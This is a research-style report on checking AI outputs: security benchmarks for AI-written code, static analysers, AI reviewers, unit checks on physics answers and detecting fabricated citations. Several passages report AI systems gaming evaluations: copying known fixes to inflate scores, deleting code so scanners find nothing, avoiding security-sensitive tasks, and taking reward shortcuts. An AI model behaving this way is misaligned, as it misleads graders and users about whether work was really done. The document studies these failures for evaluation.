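Some weaknesses don't show in what a function returns. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a password check that an AI agent wrote for the web framework Django. The check accepts and rejects the right passwords. However, it answers immediately when an account has no usable password, whereas Django's own version runs a fake check to take up time. Anyone who measured the response times could work out which usernames exist. This is a knowledge-limited error, since a reviewer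 has to know why Django runs the fake check to catch it.

### Scoring the same code for function and security

Researchers long measured function and security on separate sets of tasks, which left open whether the working programs were also the secure ones. Newer benchmarks run both kinds of test on the same code. If *F* is the share of outputs that pass the functional tests and *J* is the share that pass both kinds, the insecure share of the working code is

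$$1 - \frac{J}{F}.$$

The CWEval benchmark (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025, *CWEVAL*) tests whether code is both functional and secure. It has 119 short tasks in five programming languages, covering 31 types of flaw from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses. Each task has a secure solution and at least one insecure solution that passes every functional test, so functional tests alone would miss the flaw. The security tests check more than the returned value. Some measure how long the code runs, and others check whether it reads memory it shouldn't.

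*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests models on whole applications. Models must write each of 28 backends, the parts of web services that run on a server, in 14 frameworks, which makes 392 tasks. One backend is a calculator that receives a sum as text. The shortest solution in many languages is to evaluate the text as code, which returns the right answers but also runs any other code that a user sends. Security experts wrote attacks to test the programs for each backend. A successful attack proves that a program is insecure, but a program that withstands them all may have other flaws, so the score is an upper limit on the true share of secure programs.

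*DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) has 307 plain-language task descriptions that models can answer in Python, C++ or JavaScript. In one example, two programs return nothing when they receive a forbidden file path, but one tries to open the file first. Comparing outputs cannot distinguish them, so a small language model reads a record of each run and decides whether the attack succeeded. This model is an LLM judge, although its verdicts agreed well with human labels (an F1 score of 0.895, where 1 is perfect).

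SusVibes, the benchmark from *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, comes mainly from Carnegie Mellon University and has the most realistic setting of the four. Its 186 tasks use Python projects that average 236,000 lines. Each task starts from a change that fixed a real vulnerability. The researchers went back to the version before the fix, removed the whole feature and had a language model describe it as an ordinary request. The project's existing tests check whether the new code works, and the tests developers added with the fix check whether it is secure.

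### Results for the 2026 models

The latest large study, *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), has a similar design. It turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 tasks by removing a function, a file or a larger part of each program. Five of the six models tested produced working code on about 90% of tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that was both working and secure, at 25.1% of tasks.

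Endor Labs, which sells security tools to developers, has run newer models on an earlier 200-task version of SusVibes. The company has a commercial interest in finding insecure code, but it also corrected misleading scores. *Agent Security League* (Compagna, 2026) describes one system that seemed to solve 64% of the tasks securely, but it had copied the known fix in 163 of the 200, and its corrected score was 1.5%.

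In June, Compagna (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5, running in the programming tool Cursor, produced working code on 72.6% of the tasks and code that was also secure on 29%. A week earlier, Compagna (2026) had reported 59.8% and 19.0% for the same model in Claude Code, so the results also depend on the software around the model. Endor Labs says that Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, leads the ranking on both measures.

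A smaller experiment had very different results. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) ran Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 five times on each of 48 tasks. The code worked in 94.2% of runs, and it both worked and was secure in 86.7%.

The last column of this table applies the formula to these results:

| Benchmark | System and year of the model | Works | Works and is secure | Insecure share of working code |
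|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval | GPT-4o (2024) | 80.8% | 50.2% | 38% |
| BaxBench | OpenAI o1 (2024) | 62% | 31% | 50% |
| SusVibes | SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet (2025) | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| DualGauge, Python only | Codex, GPT-5.4 (2026) | 46.7% | 24.3% | 48% |
| SusVibes, earlier version | Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 84.4% | 7.8% | 91% |
| SusVibes, earlier version | Cursor, Claude Fable 5 (2026) | 72.6% | 29% | 60% |
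| Last Secure Code Benchmark | Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |
| 48-task experiment | Claude Code, Sonnet 5.5 (2026) | 94.2% | 86.7% | 8% |

The choice of tasks probably explains much of the range from 8% to 91%. SusVibes and the Last Secure Code Benchmark consist of features that human programmers once implemented insecurely. The original human code passes the functional tests and fails the security tests on every task, so its insecure share would be 100%. The Last Secure Code Benchmark also favours large fixes in large programs. These figures therefore describe how AI systems handle tasks on which programmers are known to have made security mistakes. The insecure share in everyday code must be lower, though none of the studies measured it.

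Comparing models on the same benchmark is more reliable. *Beyond Passing Tests* tested the strongest models of October 2026 on the older benchmarks. The closed models wrote working and secure code on 73–75% of CWEval tasks, compared with 50% for GPT-4o, and on 56–59% of BaxBench tasks, compared with 37% for the best model of early 2025. On SusVibes, the share of tasks where the leading models passed the functional tests was still 38 to 44 percentage points higher than the share where they passed the security tests.

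Progress has also been uneven across types of flaw. *Smarter, but Not Safer* (Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues) ran CWEval on four successive models from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The newest closed models were GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Nearly every attempt failed on log injection, a weakness that lets outsiders put false entries in a program's records. The newest models also made some memory errors in C and C++ that their predecessors had avoided. *AutoSUIT Bench* (Osebe, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 232 types of weakness and found that models do well on the most notorious ones but worse on those that are less notorious.

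The code was insecure partly because the prompts didn't ask for secure code. When Wu, Ge and colleagues repeated their test with one extra sentence requesting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working and secure code rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while the share that worked fell by only 1.5 points. The insecure share of its working code fell from 72% to 47%. The sentence hardly helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which gained 1.1 points. In the 48-task experiment, a similar request cut the insecure share to about 1%, but the share of working code fell from 94.2% to 88.8%.

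*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that, on tasks in C and C++, every agent tested wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure, including agents that used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A flaw that a reviewer misses can therefore make later code less secure.

Functional tests are therefore a weak first filter when security matters. Out of 100 programs by GPT-5.6 Sol on the Last Secure Code Benchmark, functional tests would reject 11 and pass 89 to the grader, and about 64 of those 89 would have a known vulnerability. Adding the security tests would leave the grader 25 to read. None of the studies reports how long a specialist would need to find the 64 flaws by hand.

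### Static analysers

A static analyser can serve as a second filter and needs no new tests. It reads source code without running it and reports passages that match its rules. A rule might flag any place where text from a user reaches a system command without a check in between. Analysers can cover millions of lines of code, including paths that no test runs. They would probably not flag `download`, because reading an entry from a list is harmless in itself, and no general rule can establish that `owner` should decide who may read it.

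Small changes in code can hide a flaw from a rule meant to catch it. Peng and colleagues give an example from CodeQL, GitHub's code analyser. Programs that forward visitors to another web address should first check that the address belongs to a trusted site, but programmers often do this badly by comparing fragments of text. The CodeQL rule looks for a few common forms of this comparison. It caught two insecure programs, missed two others that differed only slightly, and flagged a secure one.

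Vero and colleagues tested a commercial analyser, Snyk Code, on 237 working BaxBench programs written by OpenAI's o1. Snyk missed 64 programs that the experts' attacks had broken into. It also flagged 25 that had withstood the attacks, and a manual review found that 16 of these were false alarms. Judging by o1's overall scores, about half of the 237 programs were insecure, so Snyk missed more than half of the insecure programs and raised a false alarm on roughly one in seven of the secure ones.

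The same comparison showed that the experts' security tests had passed seven insecure programs that Snyk flagged. The experts had tried the right kinds of attack, but with inputs that happened not to succeed. Running both filters would have caught these seven, but somebody would have had to sort through the false alarms.

Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, found that CodeQL missed more than 20% of the vulnerabilities in AI-written code. CodeQL reported no problem in one program that runs any script a user names without checking what the script contains. Dai and colleagues conclude that one scanner isn't enough, because different scanners are good at finding different flaws.

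### Security gains from broken code

Several research groups have announced methods that make models write more secure code, and they often use CodeQL to check that code. Dai and colleagues applied one of these methods, CodeGuard+, to a model that had written a working but insecure program for handling files. The new version contained only the import lines and the function's name. It passes any security scan, but it no longer handles files.

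Measuring security and function separately can be misleading. SafeCoder trains a model on examples of secure and insecure code. Its developers reported much better security with no loss of function, but they measured the two on different tasks. When Peng and colleagues ran the trained model on CWEval, the share of working code fell from 30.8% to 15.4%, and the share that was both working and secure fell from 13.8% to 7.4%. The insecure share of the working code barely changed, from 55% to 52%. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to avoid writing code for security-sensitive tasks.

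Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, compared three such methods on tasks with tests for both function and security:

| Method | Secure according to CodeQL | Passed the tests | Did not run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 5.8% | 46.0% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 3.0% | 37.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 13.3% | 60.0% |

Tessa and colleagues conclude that static analysers overstate security by a factor of 7 to 21. Much of that gap consists of programs that do not run and may well be harmless. CodeQL's rules check code for weaknesses, not for whether it does its job, so the factor is not the analysers' miss rate.

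The exact factors may also be unreliable. A stricter count, which requires every analyser and the tests to agree, gives higher rates of secure and working code (7.0%, 10.2% and 15.5%) than the tests alone, which is impossible if both counts use the same programs and rules. The three methods also ran on models that are now very old. Even so, any AI system that learns from an analyser's verdicts may learn to delete code if that removes the warnings, so the functional tests have to run on the same output.

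### Experts as test writers

Specialists can write a security test once and run it on many programs without reading each one. For BaxBench, experts wrote one set of attacks for each of the 28 backends. The attacks use the backend's public interface or inspect the files it leaves behind, so they work in all 14 frameworks. In the main experiment, eight models wrote ten programs per task and three wrote one. That makes about 32,500 programs, too many for specialists to read, or more than 1,100 for each set of attacks.

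Writing reliable security tests takes care. The Last Secure Code Benchmark began with tests that other researchers had prepared for known vulnerabilities. Five security experts found many of these unfit for grading because the tests searched the source code for certain text, so a program could sometimes pass if its author added the right comment. The experts, with help from an AI agent, rewrote the tests to attack the running program and check what happened. As a control, they added the lines of the official fix to the vulnerable code as comments and required that this code fail the new security tests.

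A security test can also be too strict. The template program Jinja once had a flaw in how it handled attribute names on web pages. The test that came with the fix requires an error message containing "Spaces are not allowed". An AI agent wrote a check that rejected the dangerous names and some others, but its message read "Invalid character in attribute name", so it failed the test. Compagna found tests of this kind in 21 of the 200 SusVibes tasks and left those tasks out of the scores. A system that passes such a test has probably copied the official fix, so Endor Labs keeps the tasks to detect copying. For the current version of SusVibes, people checked every security test and rewrote those that depended on one solution.

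Patir and colleagues avoid the problem by defining each test as a specific attack and a result the attack must not achieve. Any defence that prevents that result passes. The `leaks` test above works the same way.

Whether a security test can be reused on other programs depends on their interface. The BaxBench attacks work on thousands of programs because every program has to accept the same requests. A company with its own invoicing software would need an expert, or at least a careful programmer, to adapt the attacks to it. The SusVibes tests are based on flaws that somebody found and fixed in human code, and a new feature has no such history. Osebe and colleagues have automated the creation and checking of security tests for their 232 types of weakness, which should reduce the experts' work on already catalogued flaws.

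### Flaws that depend on the application

Some flaws, such as writing past the end of memory, are wrong in any program. Patir and colleagues deliberately chose attacks of this kind, whose success would be unacceptable wherever the program runs. That makes their verdicts clear, but it leaves out the cases most likely to need a specialist.

Whether `download` is insecure depends on the shop. If Ben is its accountant, he should be able to read Ana's invoice, and the security test would reject a correct program. BaxBench has a real example, in which two of Snyk's warnings concerned missing limits on how many requests a user may send. Many companies set these limits in separate software, so nobody can tell from the program alone whether the missing code is a flaw.

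AI systems do worst on flaws of this kind. Wu, Ge and colleagues grouped their tasks by what a defence has to do and averaged the six models' rates of working and secure code:

| Type of weakness | Working and secure code |
|---|---|
| Memory errors | 34.3% |
| File paths | 24.3% |
| Input that runs as a command or code | 23.9% |
| Unsafe loading of stored data | 19.0% |
| Access control | 18.3% |
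| Input validation | 14.6% |
| Requests to forbidden destinations | 2.4% |
| Disclosure of private information | 0.7% |

The last two rows correspond to three successes in 126 attempts and one in 144. A good programmer habitually checks memory bounds. However, the programmer has to know which information is private in order to withhold it, and the task descriptions do not include that information. Both types stayed near the bottom when the models were told to write secure code.

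These success rates describe the systems that wrote the code, and tests may easily catch a flaw that is hard to avoid when writing it. The benchmark's tests catch disclosures reliably enough once an expert has decided what the program must withhold. An expert has to make that decision again for each application, because the users and secrets differ.

Design errors are even harder to catch. Suppose the shop lets customers reset a forgotten password by giving their postcode. Programmers can implement this perfectly and write tests that confirm it, including a security test that no one gets in with a wrong postcode. The fault is in the plan the tests are based on, since many people know a customer's postcode. A specialist has to question the plan, preferably before anyone writes the code.

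### AI reviewers

AI models have become very good at finding vulnerabilities in finished code. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6, choosing its own methods, had found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source libraries during Anthropic's tests. In May, *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) reported the UK AI Security Institute's finding that the generally available GPT-5.5 was comparable to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. On Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026), which tests how well models find and patch security bugs, the best model scored 80.4% in November. GPT-6 Luna scored 76.3% at a cost of 13 cents per test, far less than a specialist would charge.

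This makes it worthwhile to have a model review every program before a specialist does. It also fits the finding that a single sentence about security nearly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The model could avoid many of the flaws but did not until asked, and a review is another way of asking. Reviewers should probably use a different model from the one that wrote the code. In the Last Secure Code Benchmark, 198 of the 450 tasks were solved securely by at least one of the six models, whereas the best single model solved 113. This result is about writing code, so it only suggests that different models would also notice different flaws when reviewing it.

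The evidence is weaker on what a reviewer misses. A count of 500 discoveries does not measure how many flaws remained in the same libraries, which a grader needs to know before skipping part of the work. In an experiment with Claude 4 Sonnet, Zhao, Wang and colleagues had the model name the likely weaknesses before it wrote each SusVibes feature. It named about seven types per task, where on average only one was the known problem, and still missed the right one at least a third of the time. Current models would surely do better, but a long list of possible weaknesses takes up the specialist's time, as a static analyser's false alarms do.

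An AI reviewer's report is much more useful if it includes a test that demonstrates the flaw. Running the test takes almost no effort, and the result doesn't depend on the model's opinion. This works well for memory errors, where a crash or a forbidden memory access confirms the flaw. A reviewer could write the `leaks` test for the shop just as easily, but someone at the shop would still have to say whether Ben is the accountant.

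Tests that an agent writes for its own code are less convincing. On one task, Kimi K3 had to rebuild a service that imports uploaded files. It wrote 33 checks, found and fixed a problem with corrupt archives, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But it failed all four security tests because it left the program that reads the files on a default setting that is too permissive about their contents. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol chose the restricted setting and passed.

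## Unit and dimension checks on physics answers

Both sides of every physics equation must have the same dimension, and software can check this without being given the right answer. The same check works for every formula, whereas experts have to write new security tests for each kind of application.

### Units, dimensions and exponents

A *dimension* is a kind of quantity, such as length or time, and a *unit* is an agreed scale for measuring it. Metres and feet are different units of the same dimension. In 1999 NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter because one program supplied values in pound-force-seconds to another that treated them as newton-seconds, as Habera and Zilian (2026) recount in *Automated Dimensional Analysis for PDEs*. Both units have the same dimension, so a dimension check would have missed the error, and the software would have had to track units as well to catch it.

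To check dimensions, a program writes the dimensions of each quantity as a list of exponents. Mechanics needs three, for mass, length and time. A speed is a length divided by a time, so its exponents are (0, 1, −1). A force has (1, 1, −2) and an energy (1, 2, −2). The international system of units adds four more, including temperature and electric current.

The program adds the exponents of mass, length and time when a formula multiplies two quantities, and subtracts them when it divides. A square root halves the exponents, and pure numbers such as 2π have exponents of zero. A formula may add or equate two quantities only if their exponents match. For example, ½*mv*² has the exponents (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, −1) = (1, 2, −2), which are the dimensions of energy. An answer that adds *mgh* to it passes, but one that adds *mg* fails because *mg* is a force.

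The whole method fits into a few lines of Python:

```python
from fractions import Fraction

def times(a, b): return tuple(x + y for x, y in zip(a, b))
def power(a, n): return tuple(x * n for x in a)

L, g, period = (0, 1, 0), (0, 1, -2), (0, 0, 1)   # mass, length, time
half = Fraction(1, 2)

assert power(times(L, power(g, -1)), half) == period   # sqrt(L/g) is a time
assert power(times(g, power(L, -1)), half) != period   # sqrt(g/L) is not
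```

### Three wrong answers about a pendulum

Suppose someone asks an AI system how long a pendulum of length *L* takes to swing there and back. For small swings, the angle θ obeys the equation θ″ = −(*g*/*L*)θ, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The pendulum therefore has the angular frequency ω = √(*g*/*L*), and its period is 2π/ω = 2π√(*L*/*g*). The table compares this with three wrong answers:

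| Answer | Exponents | Verdict | Period for one metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2π√(*g*/*L*) | (0, 0, −1) | Rejected | Not a time |
| π√(*L*/*g*) | (0, 0, 1) | Passes | 1.0 s |
| √(2*L*/*g*) | (0, 0, 1) | Passes | 0.45 s |
| 2π√(*L*/*g*) (correct) | (0, 0, 1) | Passes | 2.0 s |

In the first answer, the system multiplied by ω instead of dividing. In the second, it found the time for a swing in one direction, which is half the period. In the third, it used the wrong physical law, since √(2*L*/*g*) is the time a stone takes to fall a distance *L*.

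A standard result called the Buckingham Pi theorem explains why the check can't separate the last three. It gives the number of independent dimensionless combinations as the number of quantities minus the number of independent dimensions. The pendulum has five quantities (its period, length, mass, starting angle and *g*) and three dimensions, which leaves two combinations. Every formula for the period *T* that passes must have the form

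$$T = \sqrt{L/g}\; f(\theta_0),$$

where θ₀ is the starting angle. The check therefore rejects any formula in which the period depends on the mass, but it accepts every function *f*. The true *f* is 2π for small swings and about 18% larger for a pendulum that starts out horizontal, so even the textbook formula is wrong there.

A dimension check can miss more errors when a problem involves more quantities. Cheng, Zhang and He (2026), in *AI Buckingham*, analysed simulations of a generator in which a conducting fluid flows through a magnetic field. The field hardly affected the fluid's average speed over the range they sampled, but a formula for that speed can have the right dimensions whether or not it includes the field.

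### What gets past the check

AI systems do make errors of this kind. A graduate-level benchmark by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), *CMPhysBench*, asks for the lifetime τ of a particle of mass *M* that decays into two particles of mass *m*. The correct answer is

$$\tau = \frac{8\pi M}{\mu^2}\left(1-\frac{4m^2}{M^2}\right)^{-1/2},$$

where μ is the strength of the interaction. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 both wrote 32 instead of 8. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly and finished by checking its units, but the same check would have approved the other two answers.

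A dimension check would also approve a plus sign in place of the minus sign. A physicist could catch that error by letting *M* shrink towards 2*m*. The decay then has almost no energy left over, so the lifetime should grow without limit, but with a plus sign it does not. In *Sensemaking of physics equations*, Hofmann, Klein and colleagues (2026) describe six ways physicists make sense of an equation, including dimensional analysis, limiting cases like this one and estimates of size. The 31 physicists they surveyed judged limiting cases harder for students than dimensional analysis. Software can also compute a limit, but somebody has to know which limit to take and what result to expect.

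Different quantities can also share a dimension. Torque, the turning effect of a force, has the same exponents as energy, so an answer that gives one where the question asks for the other will pass. Particle physicists make this problem worse by using *natural units*, in which the speed of light and Planck's constant (divided by 2π) equal 1. Mass, energy and frequency then all have the same dimension, and a missing factor of the speed of light is invisible. The lifetime formula above uses these units. Language models sometimes mix them with ordinary ones, according to Lu, Jin and colleagues (2026) in *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?*

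Wrong rules in a solution can pass several kinds of check. In *EngTrace*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) planted 60 misstated rules in engineering solutions with correct final answers. Their programs, which check values and arithmetic rather than dimensions, flagged none of them. Four language models recognised at most about a third. A dimension check would have caught only the misstated rules that changed a dimension.

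### Tools for code and formulas

Programmers can add dimension checks to their code with existing libraries. Pint attaches units to numbers in Python and reports an error if a program adds a length to a time. Boost.Units does the same for C++ when the code compiles. The mathematics library SymPy can track the dimensions of whole formulas.

Habera and Zilian extended this approach to a language in which engineers write differential equations for simulations. Formulas in this language carry no units, so their program works through each formula one operation at a time and inserts the missing scales. For example, it divides by a length for a gradient and multiplies by a length cubed for an integral over a volume. The user supplies the units of the inputs and must add the time scale by hand because the language has no time derivatives.

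Lean can check dimensions because it already checks types, but only if the author puts the dimensions into the types:

```
structure Quantity (mass length time : Int) where
  value : Float

def add {m l t : Int} (a b : Quantity m l t) : Quantity m l t :=
  ⟨a.value + b.value⟩
```

Lean accepts `add` for two lengths and rejects it for a length and a time. If the pendulum theorem uses ordinary real numbers, Lean has no dimensions to compare. A complete proof from the equation of motion would still expose a wrong factor of two, which a dimension check cannot detect.

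### Working out what the symbols mean

All these tools need the dimension of each symbol, which the letter alone doesn't determine. *T* can stand for a period, a temperature or a tension. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, about air flowing over a surface, *M* is the integral of a squared speed, not a mass or a Mach number. A program that treated it as a mass would reject correct formulas and might accept wrong ones.

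In their system, a language model assigns dimensions based on the problem description, and the software compares them with a collection of 247 physical quantities from the literature. This makes the check much easier to run on ordinary text, but the verdict then depends on the dimensions the model assigns to the symbols, even though the arithmetic on the exponents follows fixed rules. A sensible compromise would be to have the AI system list every symbol with its dimension and have the grader read the list, which takes a few seconds for a pendulum problem.

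Numbers can have hidden units as well. Doctors estimate how well a patient's kidneys work with the Cockcroft–Gault formula,

$$\text{clearance} = \frac{(140-\text{age})\times\text{weight}}{72\times\text{creatinine}},$$

and multiply the result by 0.85 for women. The formula subtracts an age from a plain number, so a dimension checker would raise a false alarm unless somebody had labelled the 140 as years. The 72 needs units too.

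Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, list two errors that are easy to make with this formula. One is to enter a creatinine level of 134 µmol/L as if it were 134 mg/dL. The other is to omit the factor of 0.85. For a hypothetical 60-year-old woman who weighs 70 kg, the correct result is about 44 mL/min. The unit error gives 0.5, which is absurdly low, and software that tracks units would catch it. Omitting the 0.85 gives 51, which looks plausible and passes every dimension check.

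### How benchmarks grade units and formulas

Physics benchmarks rarely need a dimension check because they have a reference answer, and any formula equal to the reference must have the same dimensions. But their graders, like other answer checkers, can reject a correct answer written in a different form, such as √(4π²*L*/*g*) instead of 2π√(*L*/*g*) for the period of a pendulum.

One solution is to run a strict grader and a lenient one. *Physics-R1* (Yang, 2026) uses a fixed program that accepts a number within a set tolerance or a formula that algebra software can show to be equivalent. An LLM judge then grades the same answers more leniently. On a set of 500 olympiad problems, the two graders' scores differed by 4.7 percentage points, but replacing the judge with another model changed some scores by up to 37 points.

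The grader for CMPhysBench converts units, then compares the structure of the answer's formula with that of the reference formula and gives partial credit for near misses. Its scores have a correlation of 0.90 with experts' ratings, compared with 0.56 for GPT-4o as a judge. But it gave 77.5 out of 100 to the particle lifetimes that were wrong by a factor of four, so anyone who used it as a first filter would need a very high threshold.

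Gull and colleagues' grader ignores the unit that the AI system wrote and accepts a number if it matches the reference after any conversion on a fixed list, such as metres to millimetres. This avoids rejecting 3,000 mm when the reference is 3 m, but it also accepts 3 mm. The grader agreed with experts on 93% of 300 test answers, so the rule may do little harm overall, but it lets through wrong units, which a unit check is meant to catch.

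*MedCalc-Bench*, a benchmark of medical calculations from patient notes, accepted answers within 5% of the reference. Wang, Xia and colleagues allowed only rounding differences and valid unit conversions, and used an LLM to assess the formula, inputs and arithmetic separately. With these changes, GPT-4o's score fell from 62.7% to 43.6%.

### How many errors involve units

A perfect dimension check can remove only the wrong answers whose dimensions are wrong. Such answers seem to be rare, although the evidence is limited because few studies count them separately.

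The most detailed count of unit and dimension errors is for CMPhysBench, where they made up 49 of 6,476 error labels (0.8%) across 17 models and no more than 1.8% for any one model. GPT-4o assigned the labels, and some of the counts look unreliable. Those for o3-mini and o4-mini are identical in seven of eight categories, probably because of a copying error. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026), which covers many models and benchmarks, lists unit conversion errors at 1.82%.

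The experts who examined wrong engineering answers for Gull and colleagues traced most of them to calculation errors. Conceptual errors were more common on harder problems. The experts may never have seen some unit errors, because the grader would have counted an answer as correct if it was wrong only by a factor of a thousand.

Other studies have no category for units, so they give only a rough upper limit on the number of unit errors. Yang had one annotator sort 100 wrong or partly wrong answers by Claude Sonnet. Thirty answered a neighbouring part of the question, 22 used the wrong physics, 16 contained a small numerical slip and 5 were wrong by a factor of ten or more. Confusing kilometres per hour with metres per second gives a factor of 3.6, so unit errors could fall into either of the last two groups. Even if all 21 answers in those groups were unit errors, which is very unlikely,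 most of the 100 would be wrong for other reasons. *PhysElite* (2026) also counts unit conversion errors together with arithmetic mistakes.

This check looks even less likely to catch the errors of the strongest recent models. In *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026), a test on quantum field theory, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 98.7%. Strong models still made calculation errors, answered a different question or gave a familiar textbook result that did not fit the problem. Such a result usually has the right dimensions and would then pass the check. In *PHYRD* (2026), which asks models to reproduce theoretical research, 20 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 31 errors were incomplete answers.

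Unit and dimension checks can catch even fewer of the errors in design tasks. *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025) classified the failures of three older models by hand and attributed 55–67% to missing knowledge or violated constraints, and at most 9% to pure computation errors.

There is no usable figure for how often unit errors occur in medical answers. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) attributes 80 errors to reading the notes and 66 to the calculation program that the model wrote. The second group has several causes, including unit conventions, rounding and date limits. *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?* (Levin, Orkaby and colleagues, 2025) compared 101 nurses with three language models on nine drug-dose questions, which are too few to estimate how often one kind of error occurs.

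The published shares may understate what a dimension check can catch. An algebra slip that turns *L*/*g* into *g*/*L* would probably count as a mathematical error in these studies, although a dimension check would catch it immediately. Mathematical and logical errors typically make up 20–30% of errors in CMPhysBench, and nobody has reported how many of them change a dimension. Running a dimension checker on the saved wrong answers would show how many do.

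If the check really catches 2% of wrong answers, it saves very little grading. In a set of 1,000 answers with 100 wrong, it would remove two of the wrong ones. A false-alarm rate of 1%, perhaps from misread symbols, would also reject nine correct answers. The check is more useful for new research, where there is no reference answer and an early error can invalidate pages of derivation.

Rewarding AI systems for consistent dimensions does not seem to help either. Yang trained a small model once with a reward only for correct answers and once with extra credit for consistent dimensions, tidy formatting and similar features. The model trained with the simpler reward scored 4.9 to 8.9 points higher on three of four open-ended benchmarks and roughly the same on the fourth. Yang did not test the dimension credit separately, so the other features may have caused the lower scores. But the original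 model repeatedly took shortcuts that gave wrong answers with the right dimensions, and extra credit for dimensions would reward those too.

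## Checking that cited works exist

Unit checks seem to catch few of the errors AI systems make, but reference lookups have caught hundreds of *fabricated citations*, which are references to works that do not exist. Many were in papers that expert reviewers had already approved. Language models write these references with plausible authors, journals and page numbers, and people paste them into their papers. Anyone could expose one by searching for it, which makes it an effort-limited error, but few reviewers look up every entry in a list of fifty.

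### Fabricated citations at NeurIPS and ICLR

GPTZero, a company that sells software for spotting AI-written text and fake references, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted in 2025. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists 100 fabricated citations in 53 of the scanned papers, or 1.1%. At least three reviewers had assessed each paper. GPTZero profits from concern about fake references, but it published all 100, so anyone can check them.

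Some of the fake citations were blatant. One paper cited work by "Firstname Lastname and Others", and another cited "John Doe and Jane Smith". Ansari (2026) sorted the 100 citations by hand in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* and classed 66 as complete inventions and 27 as mixtures of real and invented details. In another four, the main fault was an identifier that led to a real but unrelated paper, so the link would have worked for a reviewer who clicked on it.

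Ansari also found one of the invented references in an earlier preprint and suspects that a language model learned it there. But the preprint and the NeurIPS paper are both about a method called NFL-BA and have very similar titles. The preprint looks like a draft of the same paper, so the authors may have kept their own bad reference.

A month before the NeurIPS report, GPTZero had scanned 300 of the roughly 20,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Esau, Shmatko and colleagues report in *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions* that 50 of the 300, about 17%, contained at least one fabricated citation. Some of these papers had an average review score of 8 out of 10.

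The 300 were probably not typical. At the same rate of 17%, more than 3,000 of ICLR's 19,525 submissions would have contained fabrications. The organisers later checked every submission themselves and rejected all papers with confirmed fabrications, but they turned away only 779 (4%) without a full decision, and that count includes violations of every kind. Authors withdrew another 5,042 papers, some perhaps because of fabrications.

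The NeurIPS figure is more likely to be too low than too high. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) ran their program, RefChecker, on the proceedings of several conferences and found that roughly one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025 had at least two likely fabrications. GPTZero counted only citations that a person had confirmed as fabricated, and it mentions hundreds more. RefChecker's "likely" fabrications, however, may include false alarms.

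### How a lookup works

Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, describe a free tool on the website AtomGPT that checks one reference at a time:

1. A small language model splits the reference into title, authors, venue (the journal or conference) and year.
2. The tool searches Semantic Scholar, an index of more than 200 million papers, for the closest matches.
3. It compares the title, authors and venue with each match and scores each field from 0 to 100. The author score is the percentage of the cited surnames that appear on the real paper.
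4. It combines the three scores and keeps the best match.

The combined score is

$$S = 0.60\,s_{\text{title}} + 0.25\,s_{\text{authors}} + 0.15\,s_{\text{venue}}.$$

A reference that scores 80 or more counts as "verified", one from 60 to 79 as "partial", and anything lower as "likely hallucinated". The year does not affect the score. Other tools also check identifiers such as the DOI, a permanent code that publishers assign to an article.

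Steps 2 to 4 follow fixed rules, but the language model in step 1 may split the same reference differently on another run, which can change the verdict. The search can also return no results when Semantic Scholar is busy, and the tool then scores the reference zero.

### A real title with the wrong authors

One of the NeurIPS papers cited "Fast inference from transformers via speculative decoding", from ICML 2023, and listed its authors as Yair Leviathan, Clemens Rosenbaum and Slav Petrov. The cited paper exists, but Yaniv Leviathan, Matan Kalman and Yossi Matias wrote it.

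The title earns the full 100 points. One of the three cited surnames is right, so the author score is 33.3, and the wrong first name makes no difference. If the tool also recognises the venue, the total is 60 + 8.3 + 15 = 83.3, and the reference counts as verified. The table compares it with some variations, including a genuine reference whose title the citing author has translated into English:

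| Reference | Title | Authors | Venue | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real title, one of three authors right | 100 | 33.3 | 100 | 83.3 | Verified |
| Real title, all authors wrong | 100 | 0 | 100 | 75 | Partial |
| Real title, everything else wrong | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 | Partial |
| Genuine work, translated title (assumed 20% similar) | 20 | 100 | 100 | 52 | Likely hallucinated |

An exact title match alone scores 60 points, so the tool can never label such a reference "likely hallucinated", even if everything else in it is wrong. The tool rates the genuine work with a translated title worse than any of the three fabrications.

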